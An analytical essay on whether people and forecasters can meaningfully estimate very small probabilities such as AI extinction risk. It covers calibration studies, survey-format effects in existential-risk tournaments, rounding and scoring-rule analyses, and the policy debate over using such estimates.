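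Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded on the shuttle program's 25th mission, NASA's official estimate was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. At that rate, the chance of any such failure in 25 launches would have been about 1 in 4,000. The estimate almost certainly put the risk far too low, though Plous points out that NASA may have needed to appear confident. People also remember this estimate because the shuttle exploded, and they have no reason to remember similar estimates for machines that never failed.

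Even someone with no bias can't always expect to be well calibrated. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that, for a set of similar events, a person who doesn't learn the outcomes as she goes along should expect to be well calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. Judgments about AI are often far from independent. If a man gives low probabilities to 50 different AI disasters because he thinks progress will be slow, and progress turns out to be fast, he may be wrong about many of them at once, even if he is well calibrated on 50 unrelated questions.

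### Can anyone be a million to one sure about AI?

In 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander applied the extreme-odds experiments to AI. A charity project had published an online calculator in which users chose how likely dangerous superintelligence was within a century, and some people complained that the lowest option, 0.01 percent, was too high. One of them put the chance of even human-level AI this century at perhaps one in a million.

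Alexander replied that people who claim to be a million to one sure are wrong about 5 percent of the time, which is 50,000 times too often. (Plous's summary gives an error rate of 10 to 15 percent for odds from 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1.) To justify such a claim, he said, a person would have to be able to make a million equally difficult predictions about the coming century's technology and get only one wrong. At 25 predictions to a page, they would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace*. He also argued that people have a poor record when they predict that a technology won't arrive. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903.

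Alexander accepts that people often make correct one-in-a-million claims, such as that a particular lottery ticket will lose, because a lottery comes with a model: somebody can count the tickets and knows that they have equal chances. He is criticizing people who have no such model, or who have one and forget that it might be wrong. The way someone reached a number is therefore a better reason for suspicion than its size. Even an estimate of 1 percent may be baseless if it came only from a feeling.

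The 5 percent figure also can't be a minimum for every claim. If it were, a hundred mutually exclusive stories about the future would have a total probability of at least 500 percent, when the total cannot exceed 100 percent. The experiments used questions with two possible answers, whereas a detailed story about the future has many alternatives, and their number depends on how specifically the story is described. "AI kills everyone by one particular method" has far more alternatives than "AI causes some catastrophe".

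The record of failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Wright's remark is famous because he was wrong, and few people collect correct predictions that some invention would not appear. Deciding which predictions count as similar also takes judgment, since someone could compare human-level AI with either heavier-than-air flight or perpetual motion.

The point about models survives these objections. Suppose that a woman has an argument that the risk of an AI catastrophe is one in a million, but that the argument may be unsound. Then

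overall risk = (1−e) × risk if the argument is sound + e × risk if it is unsound,

where e is the chance that it is unsound. If e is 1 percent and the risk in that case would be 10 percent, the overall risk is about 0.1 percent, a thousand times her original figure. The one in a million hardly affects the total. To defend it, she would need to be almost as sure of her argument as of its conclusion.

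But she can't tell a 1 percent risk from a 0.1 percent risk with the formula alone. Raising e, the chance that her argument is unsound, from 1 to 10 percent raises the overall risk from about 0.1 to about 1 percent. She has to estimate e herself, and without a record of similar arguments to count, she will probably go by how sure she feels of her argument.

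## Do answers about AI risk depend on how the question is asked?

People can report how likely they think an AI catastrophe is as a percentage, a mark on a line or a ratio such as "1 in 1,000". The format should hardly matter if they have a definite probability in mind, but it may influence the number they give if they only have a feeling that the catastrophe is unlikely.

### Two percent, or 1 in 30 million

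From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of highly accurate short-range forecasts) took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

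The institute also asked 912 college graduates some of the questions. Ezra Karger, its research director, describes the survey in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Answering in percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. The institute then went back to the same people and showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, it asked them to answer in the form "1 in X".

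| Median estimate by 2100 | Extinction from any cause | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Graduates, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Graduates, as "1 in X" after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for all causes fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, and the estimate for AI fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. In log odds, each drop is almost three times the distance from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. For a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, a 2 percent risk means 160 million expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 30 million means about 270.

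The lower answers are not necessarily better. A risk of 1 in 15 million by 2100 is less than 1 in a billion per year. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so humanity would be about a thousand times less likely to go extinct in a given year than a typical mammal species, even with the risks from nuclear weapons and AI included.

We can't tell from the survey why the answers fell, because the institute changed the form of the answer and added the examples at the same time. Asking again may also have had an effect, since people can take a repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. To separate these causes, researchers would need four groups of new participants: percentages alone, percentages with examples, "1 in X" alone, and "1 in X" with examples. The examples are easy to convert to percentages, since 1 in 300,000 is about 0.0003 percent.

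Anchoring, in which a number pulls people's estimates towards it whether or not it is relevant, could explain much of the drop. Two correct reference figures were enough to make students' estimates for the rarest causes of death differ by a factor of about four, and the graduates saw several very small numbers at once. Karger recognised this objection. In a further survey, the institute removed the lowest examples from the list, and several people gave AI extinction the lowest probability that remained. He points out that they may have been badly calibrated or may have wanted to convey that the risk was very low. If they meant "as low as possible", their answers depended on where the list ended.

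Examples can also inform people. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez to guess the chance that someone in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was around 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably killed more people and raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000, which made her first guess at least 20 times too low and her second within a factor of 1.4.

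The example helped because Rodriguez already knew roughly how stings rank against lightning and lacked only a sense of scale. Someone comparing AI extinction with lightning needs a similar reason to put one above the other, and nobody can check the result. As Karger told her, one successful guess also doesn't show that examples help on average.

### Would experts' answers shift as much?

The graduates' percentages fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, both for AI and for all causes. But similar percentages from different groups are weak evidence that the percentages are right, because the graduates gave very different figures when the institute asked in another way.

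One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected the experts and superforecasters to be less affected, because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Both reasons are plausible, but according to Karger, the institute had not tried the examples and the "1 in X" form on either group by September 2024.

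A much smaller shift than the graduates' would still matter. Suppose the superforecasters' estimate for AI fell a thousandfold and the experts' fell ten-thousandfold. The superforecasters would then be at about 1 in 263,000 and the experts at about 1 in 333,000, so the experts' estimate would have gone from eight times the superforecasters' to slightly below it. These shifts are hypothetical, but the expectation that specialists would be "less affected" does not rule them out.

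The tournament's participants also had anchors, because its background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results, four of which were 5 percent. The AI experts' private first forecasts had a median of 6 percent. The experts may have stayed close to a number they had just read, or agreed with it for their own reasons.

How much closer the two groups came also depends on the scale. According to Karger, the median for AI extinction fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent among superforecasters and from 6 to 3 percent among AI experts. The gap in percentage points fell by more than half, from 5.5 to 2.6. The ratio fell only from 12 to about 8, and the gap in log odds from 2.5 to 2.1. Karger does not put much weight on the change, partly because news about AI at the time could have influenced the experts.

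*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) reports that 7 of 163 forecasters put the risk of AI extinction at exactly zero. No evidence could change the mind of someone whose credence was really zero, so these forecasters more likely meant a probability too small to be worth writing down, which could be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion.

Past accuracy doesn't help us choose between the groups' answers, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

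### How "very unlikely" becomes a number

Suppose a man feels that human extinction from AI is very unlikely but possible, and has no more exact belief than that. If he answers in whole percentages, the lowest answer above zero is 1 percent. If he fills in "1 in X", he may use the familiar phrase "one in a million". The two answers differ by a factor of 10,000, although he feels the same about the risk both times.

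Spoken answers have the same problem. Karger recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, on a podcast for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, she said that she had to be an optimist, and the chance was not zero but maybe 15 percent. That would be a low chance of rain, but it is five times the experts' median for human extinction from AI.

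Pighin et al. (2023) describe earlier findings that people tend to judge a chance to be more probable when it is written as "1 in X", such as 1 in 200, than when it is written in a form such as 5 in 1,000. This could explain why the graduates' "1 in X" answers were far lower. If 1 in 1,000 sounds alarming, someone who wants to express a slight worry will choose a larger X. The findings give this explanation only limited support, though, because they compare two ways of writing fractions and don't involve percentages.

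People asked for a percentage can give answers that are much too high, even for quantities whose true values are known. *Some notes on probability judgement* (Navarro, 2025) reproduces a YouGov survey in which people estimated the size of groups in the population. The median answer was 24 percent for gay or lesbian people and 28 percent for atheists, when each group made up about 3 percent. For bisexual people, the median was 24 percent and the true figure was 4 percent. The graduates' 2 percent for AI extinction was far below all these answers, so people can still give a low percentage when they think something is rare. But the YouGov results are a reason not to assume that a typical answer is close to the truth.

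Percentages and "1 in X" answers both leave more room for error on one side than on the other. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an "end-of-scale effect", which Baron and colleagues identified in 2014: estimates of a very low probability spread out unevenly, mostly towards the middle of the scale. Suppose that 100 people all believe a risk is 0.1 percent, but 10 of them carelessly write 10 percent. The average answer is 1.1 percent, eleven times too high. If they answer in the "1 in X" form instead, and 90 correctly write 1 in 1,000 while 10 carelessly write 1 in 10 million, the average X is about a million, which makes the risk look a thousand times smaller than people believe it is. The median is a good choice because it is right in both cases and goes wrong only if about half of the people make mistakes in the same direction.

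The set of outcomes in a question can also affect the answer. Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people are drawn towards giving every listed outcome an equal share of the probability. With two outcomes, "extinction" and "no extinction", an equal share is 50 percent. With ten outcomes, it is 10 percent. Suppose that a person moves only a tenth of the way from her own belief to the equal share:

answer = 0.9 × belief + 0.1 × (1 ÷ number of outcomes).

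With two outcomes, the last part adds 5 percentage points to every answer. A belief of 1 percent becomes 5.9 percent and a belief of 0.1 percent becomes 5.1 percent, so a tenfold difference almost disappears. With ten outcomes, it adds only 1 point, and the same beliefs become 1.9 and 1.1 percent.

Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) argue that some people write "50 percent" to mean that they have no idea, much as Enke and Graeber interpret Obama's remark about a coin flip. Researchers will count someone who does this as thinking that extinction is as likely as not, even though she hasn't given a probability.

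People also round their answers. Manski and Molinari (2010) propose treating a rounded answer as a range, whose width depends on how the same person answers other questions. If all of a person's answers are multiples of 5, an answer of "5 percent" could mean anything from 2.5 to 7.5 percent, and "0 percent" anything below 2.5 percent. The table shows how rounding and the pull towards equal shares would affect answers about the three risks.

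| Way of answering | Belief of 10% | Belief of 1% | Belief of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds to the nearest whole percent | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Rounds to the nearest 5 percent | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Moves a tenth of the way to an equal share, two outcomes | 14% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Moves a tenth of the way to an equal share, ten outcomes | 10% | 1.9% | 1.1% |

Rounding may be less of a problem near zero than elsewhere. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) found that about half the people in a large American survey rounded less near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Many people therefore seem to try to distinguish 1 percent from 5 percent, but we can infer little from this about how they treat probabilities below 1 percent.

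On a 10-centimetre line from 0 to 100 percent, 1 percent is one millimetre from the zero end and 0.1 percent is a tenth of a millimetre from it, about the width of a hair. Woloshin and colleagues (2000) designed a scale that enlarges the stretch between 0 and 1 percent, and Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011) used one to ask about the risks of swine flu. An enlarged scale lets people who believe a risk is 0.1 percent mark that answer. It may also lead everyone else to think that researchers expect answers in that range, as the list of examples may have done for the graduates. Researchers can check whether people use the enlarged stretch accurately only by asking questions with known answers.

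### Surveys of AI researchers and of an audience at Harvard

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked about extinction in several ways. One question asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

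Several patterns of answers could have produced the gap between the median and the mean. If a quarter of the researchers had written 50 percent, perhaps because they had no idea, and the rest had written 5 percent, the median and mean would have been almost exactly the same as the survey's. They would also have been nearly the same if about 13 percent of the researchers had firmly believed that the risk was 90 percent and the rest had written 5 percent. Real answers are more varied than this, but we can't tell from the median and mean alone whether the high answers came from people who didn't know or people who were convinced.

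The same survey asked other researchers how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause the same outcomes, and their median answer was 10 percent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Because different researchers answered the two questions, no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. Naming a specific way for the disaster to happen may have made it easier to imagine.

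Rounding could exaggerate the difference. Suppose everyone chooses among 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent. If 51 percent of people answer 5 percent or less, the median is 5 percent. If only 49 percent do, the median is 10 percent. The median could therefore double because one person in fifty answered differently. For the same reason, a median that stays at 5 percent from one survey to the next doesn't show that opinion hasn't changed.

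Kestin and Soares adapted the researchers' question for an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk based on his and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. The two surveyed the audience before and after, and matched the answers of 89 people. Instead of writing a number, people chose one of seven ranges:

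- under 5 percent (very unlikely or impossible)
- 5 to 20 percent (unlikely)
- 20 to 40 percent (possible but unlikely)
- 40 to 60 percent (roughly a coin flip)
- 60 to 80 percent (more likely than not)
- 80 to 95 percent (very likely)
- above 95 percent (near certain)

Someone who believed the risk was 1 percent and someone who believed it was 0.1 percent would have had to choose the same range. Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages, so both answers would have counted as 2.5 percent. The verbal labels could also have affected the answers. Someone who thinks of a 1 percent risk as "unlikely" may choose the range with that label, and so report a risk of at least 5 percent.

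Before the event, the median answer was 40 to 60 percent, the mean was 50.5 percent, and 57 percent of people put the risk at 40 percent or higher. Choosing among the seven ranges at random would give nearly the same results, because their midpoints average 50 percent and four of the seven, or 57 percent, start at 40 percent or above.

But the audience did not choose at random. After the roughly hour-long event, 61 percent chose the same range again, compared with about 14 percent expected by chance. Some may have remembered their first answer. The high answers are also unsurprising, because people who attend an evening about a book with that title are likely to be more worried than most.

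The median rose to 60 to 80 percent after the event. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 moved up. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 moved up and none moved down. The share who were very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17 to 28 percent, and the newcomers gained the most confidence. Unlike the graduates, the people at the event had heard new arguments, so their beliefs may well have changed along with their answers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous.

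Measured by the midpoints of the answer ranges, the Harvard median rose by about 0.85 in log odds. The graduates' median for AI fell by 13.3 in log odds when the institute changed the form of the question and added examples. The groups are too different for a strict comparison, and the Harvard ranges could not have shown a very large fall. Still, how a question is asked may affect people's estimates much more than an hour of argument does.

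Kestin and Soares give several reasons not to compare their audience's 50 percent directly with the researchers' 5 percent. The Harvard audience was told to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. The researchers wrote their own numbers and answered more than two years earlier.

### When the event itself changes

People should give different answers to questions that sound similar but are about different events. In the tournament, a "catastrophe" meant the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. The superforecasters gave a probability of 1 percent for extinction and 9 percent for catastrophe, while the experts gave 6 and 20 percent. The experts' estimate was therefore six times the superforecasters' for extinction, but only about twice theirs for catastrophe.

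Karger describes a later project in which the institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, the figures were 40 and 30 percent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous. Someone asked only "What is the chance of an AI catastrophe?" has to choose a date and a definition, so two people with the same beliefs could give very different numbers.

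Precise definitions don't always solve this. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. In a comment on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), Vasco Grilo suspects that many forecasters were imagining the loss of 99 to 99.99 percent of the population. A loss of 99 percent would leave about 80 million people alive.

### Unstable answers and stable beliefs

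The graduates may still have had beliefs about the risk. They put the risk of extinction from any cause at 2.5 times the risk from AI when they answered in percentages, and at 2 times that risk when they answered as "1 in X". The ratio barely changed, although both estimates were more than half a million times lower in the second format. This is only modest evidence of a stable belief, because extinction from AI is one kind of extinction, and anyone who notices that will give it the lower figure.

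Answers given in a single format can be fairly consistent with each other. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a survey of 395 people in the United States, found median estimates for human extinction of 1 percent within 50 years, 5 percent within 100 years and 20 percent within 500 years. The 100-year figure matches the graduates' 5 percent. It also fits the 500-year figure fairly well, since a constant yearly risk that adds up to 5 percent over one century adds up to about 23 percent over five. People who wrote numbers without thinking would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show whether 5 percent is the right figure.

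The institute asked the same graduates twice, so it could check whether those who gave the highest percentages also gave the smallest Xs, which the medians alone can't show. Suppose three people answer 10, 2 and 1 percent, and later 1 in 1 million, 1 in 30 million and 1 in 1 billion. Their numbers have changed enormously but their order is the same, so something about their beliefs must have survived the change of format. If the order were scrambled, we would have much less reason to think they had settled beliefs.

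Asking for comparisons instead of numbers avoids some of these problems. In a post written with the institute, Morris suggests giving people a reference risk, such as being struck by lightning, and asking whether the risk in question is higher or lower. With seven reference events at tenfold steps from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, three comparisons are enough to place a risk between two adjacent events. To test whether the reference events act as anchors, a person could start with 1 in 1,000 for half of the risks she judges and 1 in a million for the other half, then check whether her placements depend on where she started.

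A person who passed that test would have a belief precise to about a factor of ten, even if her percentages were useless. Someone who failed it might still have a definite belief that AI extinction is less likely than nuclear war and more likely than an asteroid strike. But she would have no stable way to choose between 1 percent and 0.1 percent.

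## Can skilled forecasters separate very small probabilities?

People who make hundreds of forecasts and learn how they turned out may have a finer sense of probability than graduates answering a survey. The largest test of this comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers answered questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. At the end of each year, the project gave the top 2 percent of its forecasters the title "superforecaster".

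*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used 888,328 of these forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions, to test whether exact percentages carry more information than vague words. Vague words can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30 percent, but they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he thought they meant the odds were good.

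### What rounding does to a forecast

Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and compared the Brier scores before and after. With two bins, every forecast below 50 percent becomes 25 percent. With seven equal bins, every forecast below about 14 percent becomes 7.1 percent. If the extra precision were only noise, the rounded forecasts should be about as accurate as the originals.

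The next table shows how much the Brier score worsened on the median question. The last row uses the seven verbal categories that US intelligence analysts adopted in 2015. These are narrower at the ends of the scale, and the lowest, "remote", stops at 5 percent.

| Rounding | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal bins | 22.1% | 9.9% | 141.7% |
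| Three equal bins | 7.3% | 3.6% | 54.7% |
| Seven equal bins | 1.2% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Seven bins, narrower at the ends | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The superforecasters' losses look large partly because their errors were so small before rounding. A forecast of 2 percent for an event that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25 percent raises the error to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much.

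Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins at which rounding forecasts no longer detectably reduced accuracy. For the average superforecaster, it was 11.3. Their regression implies three to four bins for the average participant who was not a superforecaster, which is close to the few grades of confidence that other researchers found in perceptual tasks. An hour of training in probability added about 0.65 of a bin and working in a team added about 0.5, while numeracy, education and scores on reasoning tests made almost no difference among people of similar accuracy. People who answered more questions also had more usable bins, but this may be partly because small losses in accuracy are easier to detect in a larger sample.

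### The lowest bin

Risks of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent all fall into the lowest of the seven equal bins. Rounding the superforecasters' forecasts in that bin made their Brier scores 86 percent worse on average and 32 percent worse on the median question. For all forecasters, rounding made the scores 3.4 percent worse on average but 0.5 percent better on the median question.

The researchers then repeated the analysis with the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened. This score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Rounding the lowest forecasts improved it for forecasters as a whole, by 1.1 percent on average and 7.5 percent at the median. Many of them had apparently been too sure that unlikely events would not happen, like the people who gave enormous odds on causes of death.

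The superforecasters' loss in this bin does not prove that they could tell its risks apart. Suppose a forecaster says 1 percent for every event in the bin, and exactly 1 percent of them happen. She doesn't distinguish between the events, yet rounding her forecasts to 7.1 percent makes her expected Brier score 38 percent worse, because 7.1 percent is too high. Friedman and colleagues also tried rounding to the average forecast in each bin, which avoids this problem, and report that their findings held. But even then, a loss in the lowest bin could come almost entirely from merging 10 percent forecasts with 1 percent forecasts, because the difference between 1 percent and 0.1 percent barely affects the Brier score.

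The superforecasters lost far less accuracy with the intelligence analysts' categories, which put 1 and 10 percent in different bins, than with equal bins. This fits the idea that they could tell 1 from 10 percent, although the lower midpoint of the "remote" category would also have reduced their losses. Neither set of bins separates 1 percent from 0.1 percent. The logarithmic analysis could not separate them either, because the researchers had to change every forecast of 0 percent to 1 percent to avoid an infinite penalty when such an event happened. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 100 percent made up 19 percent of the data.

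### Rounding can hide real information

Rounding can also make a forecaster look less discerning than she is. Suppose she says 0.1 percent for events whose true probability is 3 percent, and 5 percent for events whose true probability is 10 percent. She can tell the two kinds apart, but her figures are too low. Rounding everything to 7.1 percent removes the distinction but still improves her average Brier score, because it corrects her overconfidence. The gains that ordinary forecasters made from rounding in the lowest bin are therefore weak evidence that they could not distinguish between probabilities in that bin.

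niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, objects to rounding percentages for another reason. Bins of equal width treat 96 percent and 99.99999 percent as being as close together as 51 and 55 percent, although the first pair differ enormously in odds. Rounding can also improve a forecast by luck. If someone gives 75 percent to an event that happens, and rounding moves the forecast to 77 percent, the score gets better for no good reason. In small sets of forecasts, such accidents make the score jump up and down as the rounding gets coarser.

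niplav's alternative is to add noise. The method converts each forecast to log odds, shifts it by a random amount, converts it back to a probability and scores it. After many repetitions, it averages the scores. The noise is uniform, so with a width of 1 each forecast moves by up to half a unit in either direction. niplav then looks for the width at which the average logarithmic score has fallen by 0.01, and treats a smaller width as a sign of more precise forecasts.

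| Source of forecasts | Width of noise that lowers the score by 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, a public forecasting website | 1.19 |
| Good Judgment Project, prediction markets | 1.28 |
| PredictionBook, a website for recording predictions | 1.32 |
| Good Judgment Project, surveys | 1.50 |

niplav gives these widths in bits, but a worked example in the post matches natural logarithms, so they are on the same scale as the log odds used here. Noise with a width of 1.19 would turn a 1 percent forecast into something between 0.55 and 1.8 percent. That seems encouragingly fine, since 10 and 0.1 percent are both more than two units away from 1 percent.

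Unfortunately, the widths don't measure what forecasters know. If L is the log odds of a forecast, its logarithmic score is

L − ln(1 + e^L) if the event happens, and −ln(1 + e^L) if it does not.

Noise adds a random amount to L. In the first expression, the change in the standalone L averages to zero. The remaining term is the same in both expressions, so the expected loss from the noise is the same whether or not the event happens. A skilled forecaster and someone guessing at random would get the same result if they gave the same forecasts.

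The width depends instead on how close the forecasts are to 50 percent. If every forecast in a set were the same, these widths would lower the score by 0.01:

| Forecast | Width of noise |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 4.4 |
| 0.1% | 9.3 |

Metaculus may have the smallest width only because its forecasts were less extreme. niplav calls the cut-off of 0.01 arbitrary and suggests comparing each set with an ideal set, but that comparison would need to use the outcomes again. One way to do this would be to swap forecasts between events. If swapping a person's 1 percent and 0.1 percent forecasts did not worsen her score, she had not told those events apart.

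### Why the low end is hard to test

A swapping test would need many rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a probability of 0.1 percent, and none of them happens. The chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, if their true probability were 1 percent, and 0.999^300, or about 74 percent, if it were 0.1 percent. Her record is therefore about 15 times as likely at 0.1 percent as at 1 percent. If just one of the events had happened, her record would be only about 1.5 times as likely at the lower rate, because the chance of exactly one is 22 percent at 0.1 percent and 15 percent at 1 percent.

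To show that she can tell 1 percent events from 0.1 percent events, a forecaster has to use both figures and assign each to the right events. Suppose she does this perfectly for 300 events of each kind. On average, three of the likelier events and 0.3 of the others will happen. The difference has only about a 14 percent chance of being statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. With 1,000 events of each kind, that chance rises to about 84 percent. Friedman and colleagues had only 380 questions in total, on events of every probability.

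The Brier score also gives forecasters little reason to care. Saying 0.1 percent when the truth is 1 percent raises the expected score by

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081,

which is less than a thousandth of the superforecasters' average score of 0.093. The expected loss in logarithmic score is much larger:

0.01 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.999) = 0.014.

The opposite mistake, saying 1 percent when the truth is 0.1 percent, costs the same in Brier score and about 0.007 in logarithmic score.

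Switching to the logarithmic score doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose two people forecast the same 300 events, each with a true probability of 1 percent. One says 1 percent every time and the other says 0.1 percent. Under either rule, the first person scores better if at least two of the events happen, which has about an 80 percent chance. So a researcher who compares people on the same rare events can use either score. The Brier score becomes a serious problem when rare events are mixed with hundreds of ordinary questions and people answer different questions, because luck on the ordinary questions then outweighs the small difference in scores on the rare ones.

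### Should governments use these probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can justify a probability of human extinction from AI well enough for a government to act on it. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to extinction by AI. An astronomer can combine data on thousands of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the frequency of large ones, but there is no comparable theory of how AI will develop. The third way is to rely on the forecaster's own judgment, which they describe as a feeling "dressed up" as a number.

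Forecasters can sometimes earn trust through their records. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to catastrophes, which are very different events, and that a forecaster can have a good record despite huge errors about rare events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that he reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of F outscoring G on the logarithmic score, and a trillion on the Brier score. They conclude that this kind of overestimation is impossible to detect in practice.

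The figures are so large because F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, their scores would be identical for everything above 1 percent and would cancel out. About 100,000 forecasts would then be enough with either score. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events below 1 percent, and a researcher could ask about those alone. Overestimation of small risks is therefore hard to detect in an ordinary tournament, but not in one designed for the purpose. The other half of their objection still stands, because a person could do well on a thousand rare events and still be wrong about AI.

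They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens can never recover, so they think someone with only a vague range in mind will sensibly report the higher end. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent. Her best answer under the rule is the average, about 0.5 percent, which is half the higher figure but about 50 times the lower one. But 0.5 percent is also the probability she should use in a decision, so the rule has not made her exaggerate.

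Waiting until 2100 for an answer is another obstacle. Some researchers get around it by rewarding forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, which worked as well as ordinary scoring in a test on Covid-19 policies. The 2022 extinction tournament used the same method. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that future participants could settle on the tournament's published medians and so agree more without knowing more. The 2022 forecasts varied widely. The experts' median for extinction from AI was 3 percent, but a quarter of them gave 0.25 percent or less and another quarter gave 12 percent or more.

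They also argue that a state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that anyone who wants such restrictions has to justify the estimate behind them. They recommend that governments instead choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that everyone in this debate is already forecasting. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but one that others may read in very different ways. Hickman, who works for Metaculus and previously worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which also lacked an obvious set of similar cases. The Metaculus forecast rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion.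 On 9 February, Al Jazeera had published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". This is a single success, and all the figures are from the middle of the scale, where people are best at telling probabilities apart.

One of the essay's readers objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would increase it. The reader agreed that policies should do some good if the risk is low, but thought they should also do some good if it is high.

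A government that sets the probabilities aside still has to judge the risk. If it goes by expected loss and refuses the earlier precaution, which sacrifices half a percent of everything at stake, it is acting as though the risk were below 0.5 percent, whether or not it states that number. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden of proof on those who want the precaution. That is a view about what a state may do to its citizens, and it would still need defending if forecasters became much better at judging small probabilities.

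### Surprises about AI

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of nearer events, such as AI systems reaching particular milestones. The 2022 tournament included some such forecasts, and by mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had thought the four outcomes concerning AI systems were unlikely.

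| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

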